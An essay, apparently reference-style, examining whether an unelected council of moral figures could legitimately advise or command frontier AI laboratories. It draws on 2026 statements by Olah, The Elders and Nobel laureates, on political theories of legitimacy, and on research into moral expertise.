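# Could a neutral council of moral figures legitimately oversee transformative AI?

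## What a council of moral figures would be, and who wants one

A council of moral figures would be a small non-governmental body that advises, checks or directs the organisations building the most powerful AI systems. A moral figure is someone widely respected for character or conscience rather than for office or technical skill, such as a Nobel peace laureate, a religious leader or a former president who is still respected after leaving office. Supporters of the idea have in mind transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. They worry about frontier laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI systems of their day.

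Such a council would be small. The AI researcher Max Harms has suggested five stewards. Eleven people signed an early statement on AI by The Elders, a group of former presidents, diplomats and human rights advocates that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007. The members' role is less settled, because people use "oversight" for very different activities. In its broad sense, oversight is examining another's decisions from outside, with some power to affect them, if only by publishing a judgement. That includes both an open letter and an order to switch off a data centre.

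### Why a third party

Supporters of a council argue that neither companies nor governments are well placed to judge when to stop developing transformative AI. Companies have a financial interest in building and selling it. The governments that matter most are rivals, and each has reason to fear that caution at home will give the other an advantage. Supporters conclude that someone with no stake in the outcome should decide instead.

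The first step has support from inside the industry. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), Olah told an audience at the Vatican that every frontier laboratory, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He named the need to stay commercially viable and at the front of research, geopolitics, and pride and ambition. He added that good intentions do not free anyone from these pressures. For the second step, supporters can cite the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). The Assembly's participants expected AI to sharpen economic competition between nuclear-armed states, and they saw a few countries and corporations accumulating the most advanced capabilities.

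The third step does not follow from the other two without further argument. Rivals can check each other. Under arms-control treaties, states have inspected one another's weapons, and rivalry gives each inspector a motive to look hard. A person with no stake in a decision is free of one kind of bias, but that does not give them the right to make the decision. Legitimacy here means the right to make decisions for others. Public belief that a body has this right is a separate thing, perceived legitimacy, and a council of Nobel laureates might have plenty of it on the first day. An opinion poll could measure that belief but could not show that it was correct.

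### Four roles

How much weight the third step has to bear depends on the job the council takes on. There are four main possibilities.

| Role | What the council does | What the overseen party must do |
|---|---|---|
| Conscience | Speaks in public, invited or not | Nothing |
| Adviser | Gives its opinion when a company or government consults it | Consult the council, then decide for itself |
| Guardian | Appoints or removes the people in charge | Accept the appointment or removal |
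| Governor | Commands, for example by forbidding the release of a system | Obey |

A conscience and an adviser have only advisory power, meaning they can give or publish opinions that nobody is obliged to follow. A governor has binding power, meaning it can make decisions that the overseen party must obey. A guardian has binding power only over personnel, so it can dismiss a chief executive but has no say over what the next one does. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a guardian in this sense because its trustees elect members of the company's board.

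A council acting as a conscience wastes some people's attention when it is wrong, whereas one that governs may mistakenly block a useful medicine or approve a dangerous system, harming people who never agreed to the arrangement. An argument that justifies the open letter may therefore fall well short of justifying the order.

A council that acts only as a conscience also needs very little organisation. A few dozen people can meet for three days, publish a declaration and go home. A more permanent body needs a mandate, which is a written statement of what it may decide and who gave it that task. It also needs a way to replace its members. The existing members might choose new ones, which political scientists call co-optation, or an outside authority might appoint them. The organisers might also use sortition, which means choosing members by lot from the population, usually with a balance of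 age, sex, region and similar traits.

A council needs a source of money and information. It is independent if the party it oversees cannot control it through either of these, or through appointment or dismissal. A council that loses its independence may be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the party it oversees or another interested party. The usual protection is accountability, the duty to explain one's decisions to someone who can impose consequences. This is hard to reconcile with much of the appeal of moral figures, which is that they answer to nobody.

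Several kinds of institution already do related work. A regulator is a public body that enforces rules using legal powers. A scientific panel reports what researchers know and how sure they are. One example is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. An auditor checks a company's conduct against a standard that someone else wrote. A council of moral figures would judge what a laboratory ought to do, including where no law or standard yet applies.

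### What its likely members have asked for

The best-known recent statement against private control of AI is Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of papal teaching. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on labour and capital (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The Vatican released it ten days later. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) summarises the letter as calling for a global effort to shape and regulate AI, and urging civil society, AI builders and governments not to leave the pivotal decisions solely to technology elites. On that summary, Leo wants to involve more parties in the decisions, including governments, which is different from handing them to a few wise people.

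At the launch, Olah described the pressures on laboratories and said it was "enormously important" that people outside them pay close attention and say hard things. He closed by asking for "informed critics" and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

Some press reports made Christopher Olah's remarks sound stronger than they were. Geo.tv (2026) reported that he had called for "religious" oversight of AI. Guzik's report for OSV News quoted him accurately, but its headline was *Anthropic's Christopher Olah urges global moral oversight of AI at Vatican presentation*. An article in Fortune (2026) said he had warned that outside critics "must supervise the industry".

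The speech does not support this, and the word "oversight" does not appear in it. Olah's closing list names religious communities first, followed by civil society, scholars and governments. The text on Anthropic's website adds "all people of good will", a phrase missing from the Vatican's copy of Olah (2026). The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage* paraphrases Olah more accurately, as saying that outside scrutiny from religious leaders, governments and civil-society institutions was essential.

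In fairness to the reporters, a critic who publishes judgements does exercise oversight in the broad sense. But "supervise" is a stretch, because it suggests someone whom the laboratory must obey, and Olah asked only for consciences, and perhaps advisers. He named three questions on which he thought the Church's voice was most needed: what the world owes the global poor if AI displaces labour on a very large scale, what human flourishing looks like once AI is everywhere, and what AI models are. He did not include whether a laboratory should train or release a particular system. A co-founder of a frontier laboratory has an obvious reason to prefer critics who cannot stop him, and Olah's own account of incentives gives no reason to think his request is free of their influence, though the request may still be sincere.

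The Elders are the closest existing group to the council that supporters imagine. They are a small group of famous people who no longer hold office, and they have an AI programme. On their programme page, *Artificial Intelligence*, they say they want AI "governed by governments". They plan to press governments to subject AI to the rule of law and to work towards a global body that sets norms. They also plan to support negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. They will talk to frontier companies, safety institutes and people left out of the debate. They claim for themselves "a moral voice" and the power to convene.

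The Elders' earlier statement, made when Mary Robinson chaired the group, was more specific about who should hold binding power. They asked a country or group of countries to request, through the UN General Assembly, that the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, draft a treaty. The treaty would create an international AI safety agency, with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as models. The Elders did not propose a seat for themselves in this plan.

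A later declaration, The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, has sixteen signatories. Five are former presidents and prime ministers. Most of the others are researchers, including Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Ressa signed as well. The signatories accept the first step of the case for a council by rejecting the claim that companies will regulate themselves. But they dismiss rivalry between states as an excuse, listing "geopolitical competition matters more than public safety" among the misleading reasons people give for leaving AI unregulated. So the people best placed to sit on such a council respond to the failure of governments by calling on governments to do better.

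One can discount this a little, because former heads of government spent their careers in the state and may overrate it. Tact may also play a part, since a group that demanded power for itself might soon lose the reputation that made anyone want to give it power. Even so, the three texts contain no hint of a wish to direct laboratories.

The largest gathering of this kind, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, took place on 14–16 July 2026 at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence outside Rome. The Nobel Laureates Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War initiated it together with a doctors' organisation, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), and the Vatican hosted, according to IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Most participants were not laureates. More than 200 people took part, of whom 30 were laureates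 or laureate organisations, according to Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026). Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) report in *AI for peace* that over a dozen laureates signed the assembly's Rome Declaration. Clarke notes that experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also attended, which presumably made the discussion better informed and the assembly a little less detached from the industry.

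The participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly asked for a good deal:

- Developers should publish the principles that guide their models' behaviour, and bear liability when the models depart from them.
- No organisation should start, and no government should permit, fully automated recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems with no human in the loop) without the means to monitor it and, if necessary, halt it.
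- States should adopt a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems.
- Governments, corporations and international organisations should make possible a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, using verification and both internal and external evaluations.

The declaration also backed the UN scientific panel. It leaves room for a new kind of council only where it calls for more research and dialogue on "new institutional pathways" for international governance, and it doesn't propose any. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, thought the declaration was a useful starting point whose practical value would depend on governments and international organisations turning it into rules. On 29 July more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders also appealed to a government. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier",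 asked the United States to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

Another group of eminent retired people, the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, commissioned experts instead. The Council consists of everyone who has held that presidency. In *Governance of the transition to AGI*, on the blog dw2 (2025), David Wood compares it to the British House of Lords, where former members of the Commons often show more wisdom and objectivity than they did in the thick of party politics. The case for moral figures rests on the same idea, that people judge more freely after leaving office. At a meeting in Seoul in 2024, the former presidents called for a panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a broad range of tasks. The nine-member panel, led by the futurist Jerome Glenn,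 included Bengio and Russell. It delivered its report to the former presidents at their meeting in Bratislava in April 2025. The Council's *Bratislava Declaration* (2025) records that 14 of them attended, a record number.

The panel wanted a General Assembly session devoted to AGI and proposed four measures for that session to consider. A global observatory would track progress and warn member states early. An international system would certify AGI as secure and trustworthy. A UN framework convention would set tiers of risk, with stricter measures for each and red lines on development. Finally, a study would assess whether a UN agency for AGI, something like the IAEA, was feasible. All of these would belong to states. The former presidents had a fairly modest advisory role, lending their name and access. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United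 Nations* (2025) announced that the report had gone to the Assembly's sitting president. Wood doubted that the Assembly would ever pay enough attention. A year later, the panel's chair was still putting the same "urgent considerations" before the former presidents in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026).

These appeals are not independent of one another, because several people took part in more than one. Bengio, Russell and Ressa all signed The Elders' declaration. Bengio and Russell also sat on the AGI panel, and Bengio and Ressa co-chair the UN scientific panel. Ressa was on the programme at Castel Gandolfo as well (Dumont, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, 2026). Juan Manuel Santos, the former president of Colombia who chairs The Elders, signed the Rome Declaration, as did his fellow Elder Denis Mukwege (The Elders, *Humanity at the Threshold*, 2026). Anyone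 choosing members for a moral council would probably start with these people, most of whom have publicly said that its work belongs to governments.

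## What could give an unelected council the right to oversee

The reluctance of its likely members does not settle whether a council would have the right to oversee AI, since people sometimes decline power they are entitled to. Political theorists have proposed several tests for when one party may decide for another. A council does well on some and badly on others, depending largely on whether it gives advice or orders.

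### The right to decide and the belief in it

Arguments about whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate are typically about whether it has the right to rule, not whether people believe it does, as Buchanan and Keohane (2006) point out in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. An institution can have that right without public belief in it, or the belief without the right. If a council's widely admired chair secretly took money from one of the laboratories she judges, the public's strong belief in her council would be mistaken. A properly constituted court, on the other hand, keeps its right to decide the next case even if the public comes to despise its judges after one unpopular verdict. Buchanan and Keohane worry about this second kind of error, because a public with unrealistic standards may abandon an institution that deserved its support, and the institution may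 then stop working.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Legitimacy* distinguishes legitimate authority from authority that is merely effective, such as a gang's when it controls a port. It also describes a view that a state may be permitted to issue commands that citizens have no duty to obey. A council's order therefore raises three questions: whether the council may issue it, whether the laboratory must comply, and whether anyone may force the laboratory to do so.

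### An opinion in February, an order in March

Suppose a laboratory plans to start a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data, on 1 April. A council of nine respected people, whom no government appointed, learns from the laboratory's staff that its tests for dangerous behaviour will not be ready until June. In February the council publishes an opinion that the run should wait three months, but the laboratory carries on preparing. In March the council orders the delay on the same evidence and reasoning, and the company that rents the laboratory its chips has agreed to switch them off if the laboratory disobeys.

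The February opinion needs very little justification, because anyone may publicly call a company reckless, provided they are honest and take reasonable care over the facts. The laboratory can weigh, answer or ignore the opinion.

The line between giving an opinion and giving an order is not always clear, however. Buchanan and Keohane define ruling broadly, as making rules and trying to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience or rewarding obedience. The council has only given an opinion if insurers read it and decide for themselves to charge a defiant laboratory more. But if the council arranged the higher charge with the insurers beforehand, its action is closer to an order and needs some of the same justification.

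### Votes, results and procedure

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from the participation of the people who will live under a decision, and output legitimacy comes from solving their problems effectively. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt 2012) added a third, throughput legitimacy, which comes from the process between participation and results. Schmidt describes this process as governing with the people.

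The council has no input legitimacy, because the people affected by the training run did not choose its nine members and cannot remove them. Choosing members by lot would help a little, since everyone would have had a chance of selection. The March order therefore has to be justified by its results, and in March there aren't any. If the laboratory waits, finds a serious flaw in May and fixes it, the council can point to a benefit. If the laboratory finds nothing, people will disagree about whether the delay was a waste or a sensible precaution, and later events may not settle the question. A central bank can show critics decades of inflation figures, but a new council would be asking for obedience based on results it only expects.

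Procedure is the part of its legitimacy that the council can control from its first day. Schmidt judges procedure by its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation with interested groups. The council could hear the laboratory before deciding, publish its reasons, disclose its members' interests and invite comment from people whom a delay would harm. It has strong reason to do so, because Schmidt finds that oppressive, incompetent, corrupt or biased practices also cast doubt on input and output legitimacy. Bribery in a parliament, for example, can cast doubt on the legitimacy it gained from being elected.

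However, it is hard to see how good procedure could replace the missing input. Nine people who appointed themselves are still self-appointed when they vote, even if they consult everybody first. This hardly matters for the February opinion, because an opinion needs no electorate behind it, and good procedure makes it more worth reading.

### A standard for a world without a global electorate

Buchanan and Keohane designed their standard for bodies such as the WTO, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the UN Security Council. These bodies issue rules across borders and attach consequences to them, but states must consent to their design and major actions. A private council is not such a body, so the standard applies to it only by analogy. It is still worth applying because Buchanan and Keohane designed it for the problem that supporters of a council raise, where decisions affect people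 everywhere and no electorate includes them all.

They reject three simpler standards. State consent is inadequate because many states violate their own citizens' human rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state to consent would also give tyrannies a veto. Consent by democratic states is better, but a weak democracy may join an institution only because staying out would be ruinous, and democratic governments tend to disregard foreigners. Global democracy fails because there is no global public, meaning a worldwide political community that habitually discusses common questions and agrees on what those questions are.

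Their own standard retains part of this by presuming that an institution is illegitimate unless democratic states consent to it on an ongoing basis. The presumption can be overcome. For example, a body set up to restrain unjust wars would not lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging one objected. But the council is presumed illegitimate at the start because it has not asked any state for consent.

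They then add three criteria. The first is minimal moral acceptability, which means an institution must not persist in serious injustices, especially violations of the least controversial human rights. The council easily meets this criterion, since a three-month pause in computing would not normally violate anyone's right to physical security, liberty or subsistence.

Comparative benefit is harder to show, because the institution must provide something that people could not otherwise get. Its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. If a public regulator could lawfully order the same delay as the council, the council's order adds little and creates confusion about whom to obey. If no regulator can, the council has a better case, but only if the delay achieves something, which it may not if a rival laboratory trains a similar model in the meantime.

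The remaining criterion is integrity, which requires an institution's conduct to roughly match its declared procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that in the 1990s the IMF relaxed enforcement of its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons. Their most striking example is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell $64.2 billion of oil under sanctions to pay for humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. Buchanan and Keohane consider the most damning charge to be that the UN's own overseers did not follow the organisation's accountability procedures. A council would fail in the same way if it delayed this laboratory's run but approved a similar one at a laboratory headed by a member's old friend. In March nobody can tell whether it would, because the council has not yet acted.

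Buchanan and Keohane treat these criteria as presumptive. The more of them an institution meets, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Because outsiders will struggle to tell whether an institution meets them, Buchanan and Keohane also require it to provide the information outsiders need to challenge it, including to challenge its goals and whom it answers to. They compare an institution that refuses to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, which entitles the buyer to assume the worst.

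I would expect this to be the requirement that gives the council most trouble in practice.

The council's evidence about the unfinished tests came from the laboratory's staff, and some of it may be confidential for commercial or security reasons. Outsiders would then have to take the council's word, which the used-car buyer refuses to do.

This account is much more favourable to the February opinion. Institutions stay legitimate partly because independent outsiders gather information about them, check it and publish it in a form that others can use. A council that publishes opinions is one such outsider. Buchanan and Keohane think that many separate civil society groups do this monitoring best, and that legislatures are better at imposing sanctions. Under the division of labour they propose, the council should publish what it knows about the tests, and a legislature should decide whether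 to stop the run.

### Acting better by obeying

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked a different question: why should anyone ever submit their will to someone else's? His answer, which he revisits in Raz, *The Problem of Authority*, is that an authority earns its position by serving the people it directs. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out the two main conditions:

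- The normal justification thesis: you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following the authority's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
- The independence condition: the matter is one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for yourself.

In Placani's example, a yacht club's board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member has reasons to want the marina to run well, and the board is better placed to judge what that takes. It is also not very important to her to decide about inflatable slides herself. So the ban binds her. It replaces her own considerations for and against the slide, rather than being added to them, because the board has already weighed them (or should have).

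This explains the difference between the opinion in February and the order in March. The laboratory can weigh the opinion against its costs and schedule, but if the order has authority, the laboratory should comply without weighing it against them.

Whether the order has authority depends on whether the laboratory or the council judges better. The laboratory has its own reasons not to train a dangerous model, because it does not want to hurt people, be sued or lose its staff. It also knows far more than the council about its systems. But it is under the commercial and competitive pressure that Olah described at the Vatican, and people under pressure to finish can persuade themselves that the tests are good enough. The council probably has less of that bias. It might judge better than the laboratory on a narrow question, such as whether the laboratory is breaking its own promise to finish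 testing first, but much worse on whether the tests are any good. Raz's conditions could therefore give the council authority over only the narrow question.

On Raz's conditions, an order that binds all rival laboratories can be easier to justify than an order that binds only one. Each of three laboratories might have good reason to wait only if the others also wait. An order binding all three could then help each of them do what it has reason to do, while an order to one may only give the lead to a less careful competitor.

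The independence condition is a minor obstacle when the council oversees a company, because a company has only a modest interest in deciding for itself even when it decides badly. It would be a serious obstacle if the council gave orders to a democratic government, since it matters to citizens that they make such decisions themselves.

Placani doubts that people can know when Raz's conditions hold. Subjects are supposed to be able to judge reliably whether an authority is legitimate, but it may be unclear what the right reasons support, and there may be no common scale for comparing acting well with deciding for oneself. Often they can justify only acting as if the authority were legitimate. The laboratory is in this position in March. It has no record of past decisions from which to estimate whether the council's judgement is better than its own, and each side will sincerely believe that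 its own is better.

Other critics think the account leaves something out. The most common moderate objection, according to the summary of Raz's article, is that political authority presupposes a special bond between rulers and ruled. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that sound outcomes cannot fully explain why democratic decisions have authority. If so, a council could give excellent directions and still lack a source of authority that a mediocre parliament has.

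### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do. But he denies that those people should therefore rule, and calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation you need, but her right to perform it comes mainly from your consent.

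His alternative is a test of acceptability. In the version in Estlund (2009), a political justification must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. The deliberately bland term "qualified" excludes people whose objections carry no moral weight, such as those who believe that their race has a right to rule others, but it includes many people who are mistaken. One of his examples applies well to a council of moral figures. Even if the pope has direct access to God's will, it does not follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

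The March order has trouble with this test even if every member of the council is as wise as supporters think. An engineer who is neither crazy nor vicious may believe that the council exaggerates the danger, and an equally reasonable patient may think that it undervalues the medicines a better model could help discover. Two standard objections to giving the competent more power, described by Landa and Pevnick (2019), also apply here. Reasonable people will disagree about who is competent, and even if they agreed, the chosen group might have biases that it does not notice. Nine eminent people could easily share some biases, especially since most of them are old and well travelled.

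Estlund argues that a decision can be binding even when it is wrong, and he compares democracy to a jury trial. A jury's mistaken verdict still binds the jailer, because trials tend to get things right and qualified people can accept that they do. A coin toss would be equally fair, but nobody would think it binding. By this standard, a council could have authority without being infallible or the most accurate judge available. However, the council would need more than a reputation for conscience. It would need a procedure that is better than chance and that qualified people can accept as such.

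Estlund's idea of normative consent offers a second possible basis for the council's authority. Suppose you owe me a great deal of help and I ask you to clean my garage under my direction. If it would be wrong of you to refuse, he argues, you are under my authority whether you agree or not. A supporter of the council could argue that, given the danger, it would also be wrong for the laboratory to refuse the council's authority, so its refusal doesn't count. But refusing is wrong only if the council is the right body to accept, and a laboratory that offers to obey a public regulator instead has a decent answer. Estlund also says that in the garage case you would have a duty to help, but I could not force you, so the council's arrangement with the chip company would need a separate defence.

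*Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of the book, contends that the acceptability test does not block every argument for rule by the knowledgeable, and that Estlund overlooks some plausible forms of it. The easy alternative to the test is to deny that anyone knows better, but, as *Authority and Expertise* observes, it then becomes difficult to make sense of how we criticise politicians and choose between candidates.

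All four accounts permit the February opinion. None supports the March order as it stands, but the order's faults differ from one account to another, so the accounts suggest different changes.

| Account | Premise that fails for the order | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Input, output and process | That the people affected had a say, or have seen good results | Appointment by an elected body, or a record of good decisions |
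| Buchanan and Keohane | That democratic states consent and outsiders can check the evidence | A statute or treaty, with publication of the evidence |
| Raz | That the laboratory will act better by obeying, and can know this | A narrow remit, a track record, and orders that cover rivals too |
| Estlund | That all qualified people could accept the council's claim to decide | A procedure that they could accept |

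The laboratory's own consent would be a simpler source of authority. If the laboratory signed an agreement in January to obey the council on questions of timing, much as a patient consents to an operation, the council's March order would be fairly easy to defend. But the agreement would bind only that laboratory, and the laboratories that most need oversight are probably the least likely to sign.

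### What public trust would add

Suppose pollsters asked a national sample whom they trusted to oversee AI, and 70% chose independent moral leaders over companies or the government. This would be good evidence that politicians could set up a council without a public outcry, and that a laboratory would damage its reputation by defying the council's opinions. Buchanan and Keohane think that multilateral institutions thrive only if democratic publics regard them as legitimate, so trust has some effect on whether a council could deliver the benefits that would justify it.

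The survey result would be much weaker evidence of a right to give orders. Some respondents would choose the council because they dislike the other options. Others might trust it to tell the truth without wanting it to command anyone, and a question about "oversight" would not distinguish them from respondents who do want that. A national sample also leaves out most of the people whom the training run affects. On Estlund's test, if the 30% have qualified objections, the majority's admiration for the council does not override them. It would be better to describe the three-month delay and ask respondents whether the council should be able to impose it on a laboratory that disagrees, even when they think the council is wrong.

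### The case for acting anyway

The best argument for the council is that its nine unelected members should be compared with the people they want to overrule, not with an ideal democracy, against which they look bad. A handful of executives made the decision that the council wants to override in March, and nobody affected elected them either. If the model is dangerous, starting the run exposes people all over the world to a risk they never accepted. No existing body represents all those people. The laboratory's home government answers to its own voters, and a farmer in another country has no vote there. Letting the run go ahead therefore also imposes a decision on people without their consent, and it is hard to see why the executives should get the benefit of the doubt.

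This argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the status quo needs no defence, but it does less to establish the council's own right to oversee AI. If nobody represents the farmer, the council doesn't represent him either, and his lack of representation might show only that nobody yet has the right to decide for everyone. The danger gives somebody a reason to stop the run, but it is not a reason to give the decision to these nine people rather than to another nine who would let the run go ahead.

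The democratic reply is that the council should take its evidence to a legislature. A legislature can order the delay itself or give the council a mandate to do so, and voters can later punish legislators for choosing badly. The farmer still has no vote, a weakness Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge when they say that the consent of democratic states is not enough. But a statute would give the council the consent of some of the people affected, when it would otherwise have the consent of none. This reply is less convincing if the legislature will not act before 1 April.

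Supporters then appeal to emergency. Some people who work on the safety of advanced AI argue, roughly, that a competent worldwide collaboration would ideally steer the transition to very powerful AI, but none exists, so preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever is in place when the danger arrives. They think waiting for a committee would be a mistake, given how committees usually perform. In their view, those who act should do only what is needed to remove the danger, without fixing their own moral opinions in place, and then hand the larger questions about the future to a process that lets people change their minds.

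The first half of this argument can support a council, but the argument was not made for councils and does not suit them very well. "Whoever is in place" is more likely to be a laboratory's chief executive or a government official than nine people who meet every few months. A council is a committee, so the complaint about committees applies to it. The restriction on imposing one's moral opinions also fits poorly with a council whose members were chosen for their moral opinions.

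The argument supports the delay better than it supports the council. A pause is limited and mostly reversible, and it leaves the larger questions open. But a rival may use the three months to get ahead, and the council could use the same power to order further pauses.

Buchanan and Keohane allow that, in hard cases of this kind, an institution that fails one or two of their criteria might still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, if doing without it would be "sufficiently grim", and if it has the resources and the will to correct its failings. The council could try to meet the last condition by making its order lapse after three months unless a legislature confirmed it. That would make the order considerably easier to defend, but the council would also be conceding most of the democratic reply, because the legislature would have the final decision.

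An emergency can justify intervening without giving the person who intervenes any general authority. A passenger who pulls the emergency brake because she sees a child on the line has done the right thing, but she does not become the driver. She can also point to the child, whereas well-informed people disagree about whether a given training run is dangerous at all. If the danger were plain to every reasonable person, almost anyone could justify stopping the run, and the council's moral standing would add little. Where the danger is in dispute, the council is asking others to accept its judgement that there is an emergency, which raises Estlund's question again.

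## Whether moral standing is a qualification

A council that asks others to accept its judgement about a training run must give them reason to think its judgement is good. Supporters usually point to who the members are. But a moral reputation combines four qualities that a person can have separately: knowing what is right, wanting to do it, judging well under pressure, and being believed by the public.

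Suppose one member is a retired bishop who spent six years in prison for opposing a dictatorship. A laboratory wants to release a model that would help rural clinics diagnose illnesses but would also help criminals defraud bank customers. The bishop's years in prison are good evidence that she acts on her convictions even when she suffers for it. They are much weaker evidence that she can weigh missed diagnoses against stolen savings. Resisting a jailer is also different from resisting a friendly chief executive who tells her that patients are dying while she deliberates.

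The people setting up the council can observe some of these qualities before they appoint her. Public belief is the easiest, since a pollster could measure it in a week. Motivation is harder, but people who give up money, freedom or office for a principle reveal something about what they want. Someone who never faced such a choice may be just as principled but would lack this evidence. Past conduct under pressure is useful evidence to the extent that the pressure resembles what she would face on the council. Knowledge of what is right is the hardest of the four to observe, and philosophers disagree about whether some people have much more of it than others.

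### Whether there are moral experts

In the *Republic*, Plato gives power to guardians who know what is good and who have passed a long selection. Their elders test them from childhood with fears and pleasures to see whether they abandon their convictions. The best then study mathematics for ten years and philosophical argument for five, and spend fifteen more in junior offices. Those who pass every stage take turns at ruling from the age of fifty, and they may own almost nothing. Plato was trying to check knowledge, motivation and judgement under pressure separately. His scheme needs people who can already recognise a good guardian, and the first generation has nobody to do this. In the *Protagoras*, Plato gives a good argument for the other side, that everyone in a city teaches virtue to some degree, much as every Greek speaker teaches Greek.

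The best-known modern case for moral expertise is the philosopher Peter Singer's short 1972 article "Moral Experts", which he recalled in a lecture (Singer (2024)). Singer argued that reaching a sound moral view takes work. You have to collect facts, see which ones matter, combine them with your principles and watch for your own bias. He concluded that it would be surprising if moral philosophers did no better at this than other people, since they have practice in spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts and can think about moral questions full time.

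Lohmar gives a more recent defence in *Our Epistemic Superiors in Moral Matters*. Most people accept that their future self will sometimes answer a moral question more reliably than they would now, because by then they will have prepared properly. Lohmar argues that moral philosophers have prepared far more than that, so they should be more reliable still.

Both arguments are a problem for a council of moral figures because they favour choosing people who have training and time, whereas the bishop's admirers chose her for her courage. If preparation is what improves moral judgement, the organisers might gain more by giving ordinary members three months and a good library than by finding better-known members.

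David Archard, also a philosopher, argues in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (2011) that even trained philosophers lack moral expertise. He rejects several popular reasons for doubting their expertise, including the extreme disagreement among moral philosophers and the difficulty of identifying an expert. His own reason is that moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already understand and live by. Philosophers can develop those precepts further, but they have no special source for them. Archard adds that the values of autonomy and democracy count against asking others to defer to philosophers. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, replies that the argument from common-sense morality fails.

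Archard's argument leaves room for some moral expertise. Arithmetic, like moral reasoning, starts from things everyone knows, and accountants are still better at it than most people. But the comparison is limited, because moral judgments can't be checked the way a client can check an accountant's sums.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath makes this difference central in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). We can test a weather forecaster without knowing any meteorology, by waiting to see whether it rains. There seems to be no such independent check on a supposed moral expert. If the bishop says that the fraud risk outweighs the diagnoses, I can compare her answer only with the opinions of other people whose expertise is equally unproven, or with my own moral opinion, and if I already trust my own enough to judge hers by it, I have little need of her advice.

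An observer can partly check the bishop's moral judgment by seeing whether she gets the facts right and whether she treats two laboratories alike when they do the same thing. Hindsight offers another partial check, since almost everyone now agrees that the early opponents of slavery were right. But that agreement took generations to form, which is too long for a laboratory that wants to release its model in the spring. It also relies on present moral views, which later generations may reject.

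### Trained judgement in experiments

Researchers have most often checked for consistency, usually with the trolley problem, in which a runaway railway car will kill five people unless you sacrifice one. You either divert the car onto a side track where one person stands (Switch) or shove someone in front of it (Push). People who see Push first tend to judge Switch more harshly. If philosophers have steadier moral judgement than other people, the order should affect them less.

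In the first large test, expertise in philosophy did not make people's moral judgments less sensitive to the order in which they saw the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order had effects of similar size on philosophers and two comparison groups. It also affected which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had first seen Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Only 46% endorsed it if they had first seen Push, in which someone pushes a person in front of the trolley to save five. Some of them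 had apparently reached a verdict under the influence of the order and then chosen a principle to fit it.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two trolley cases in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The researchers told half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

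Across all participants, the Switch case scored 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Philosophers were no less affected than the others, and reflection did not reduce the effect. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave the two cases the same rating when Switch came first, against 56% when it came second. This shift was larger than the one among other philosophers, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

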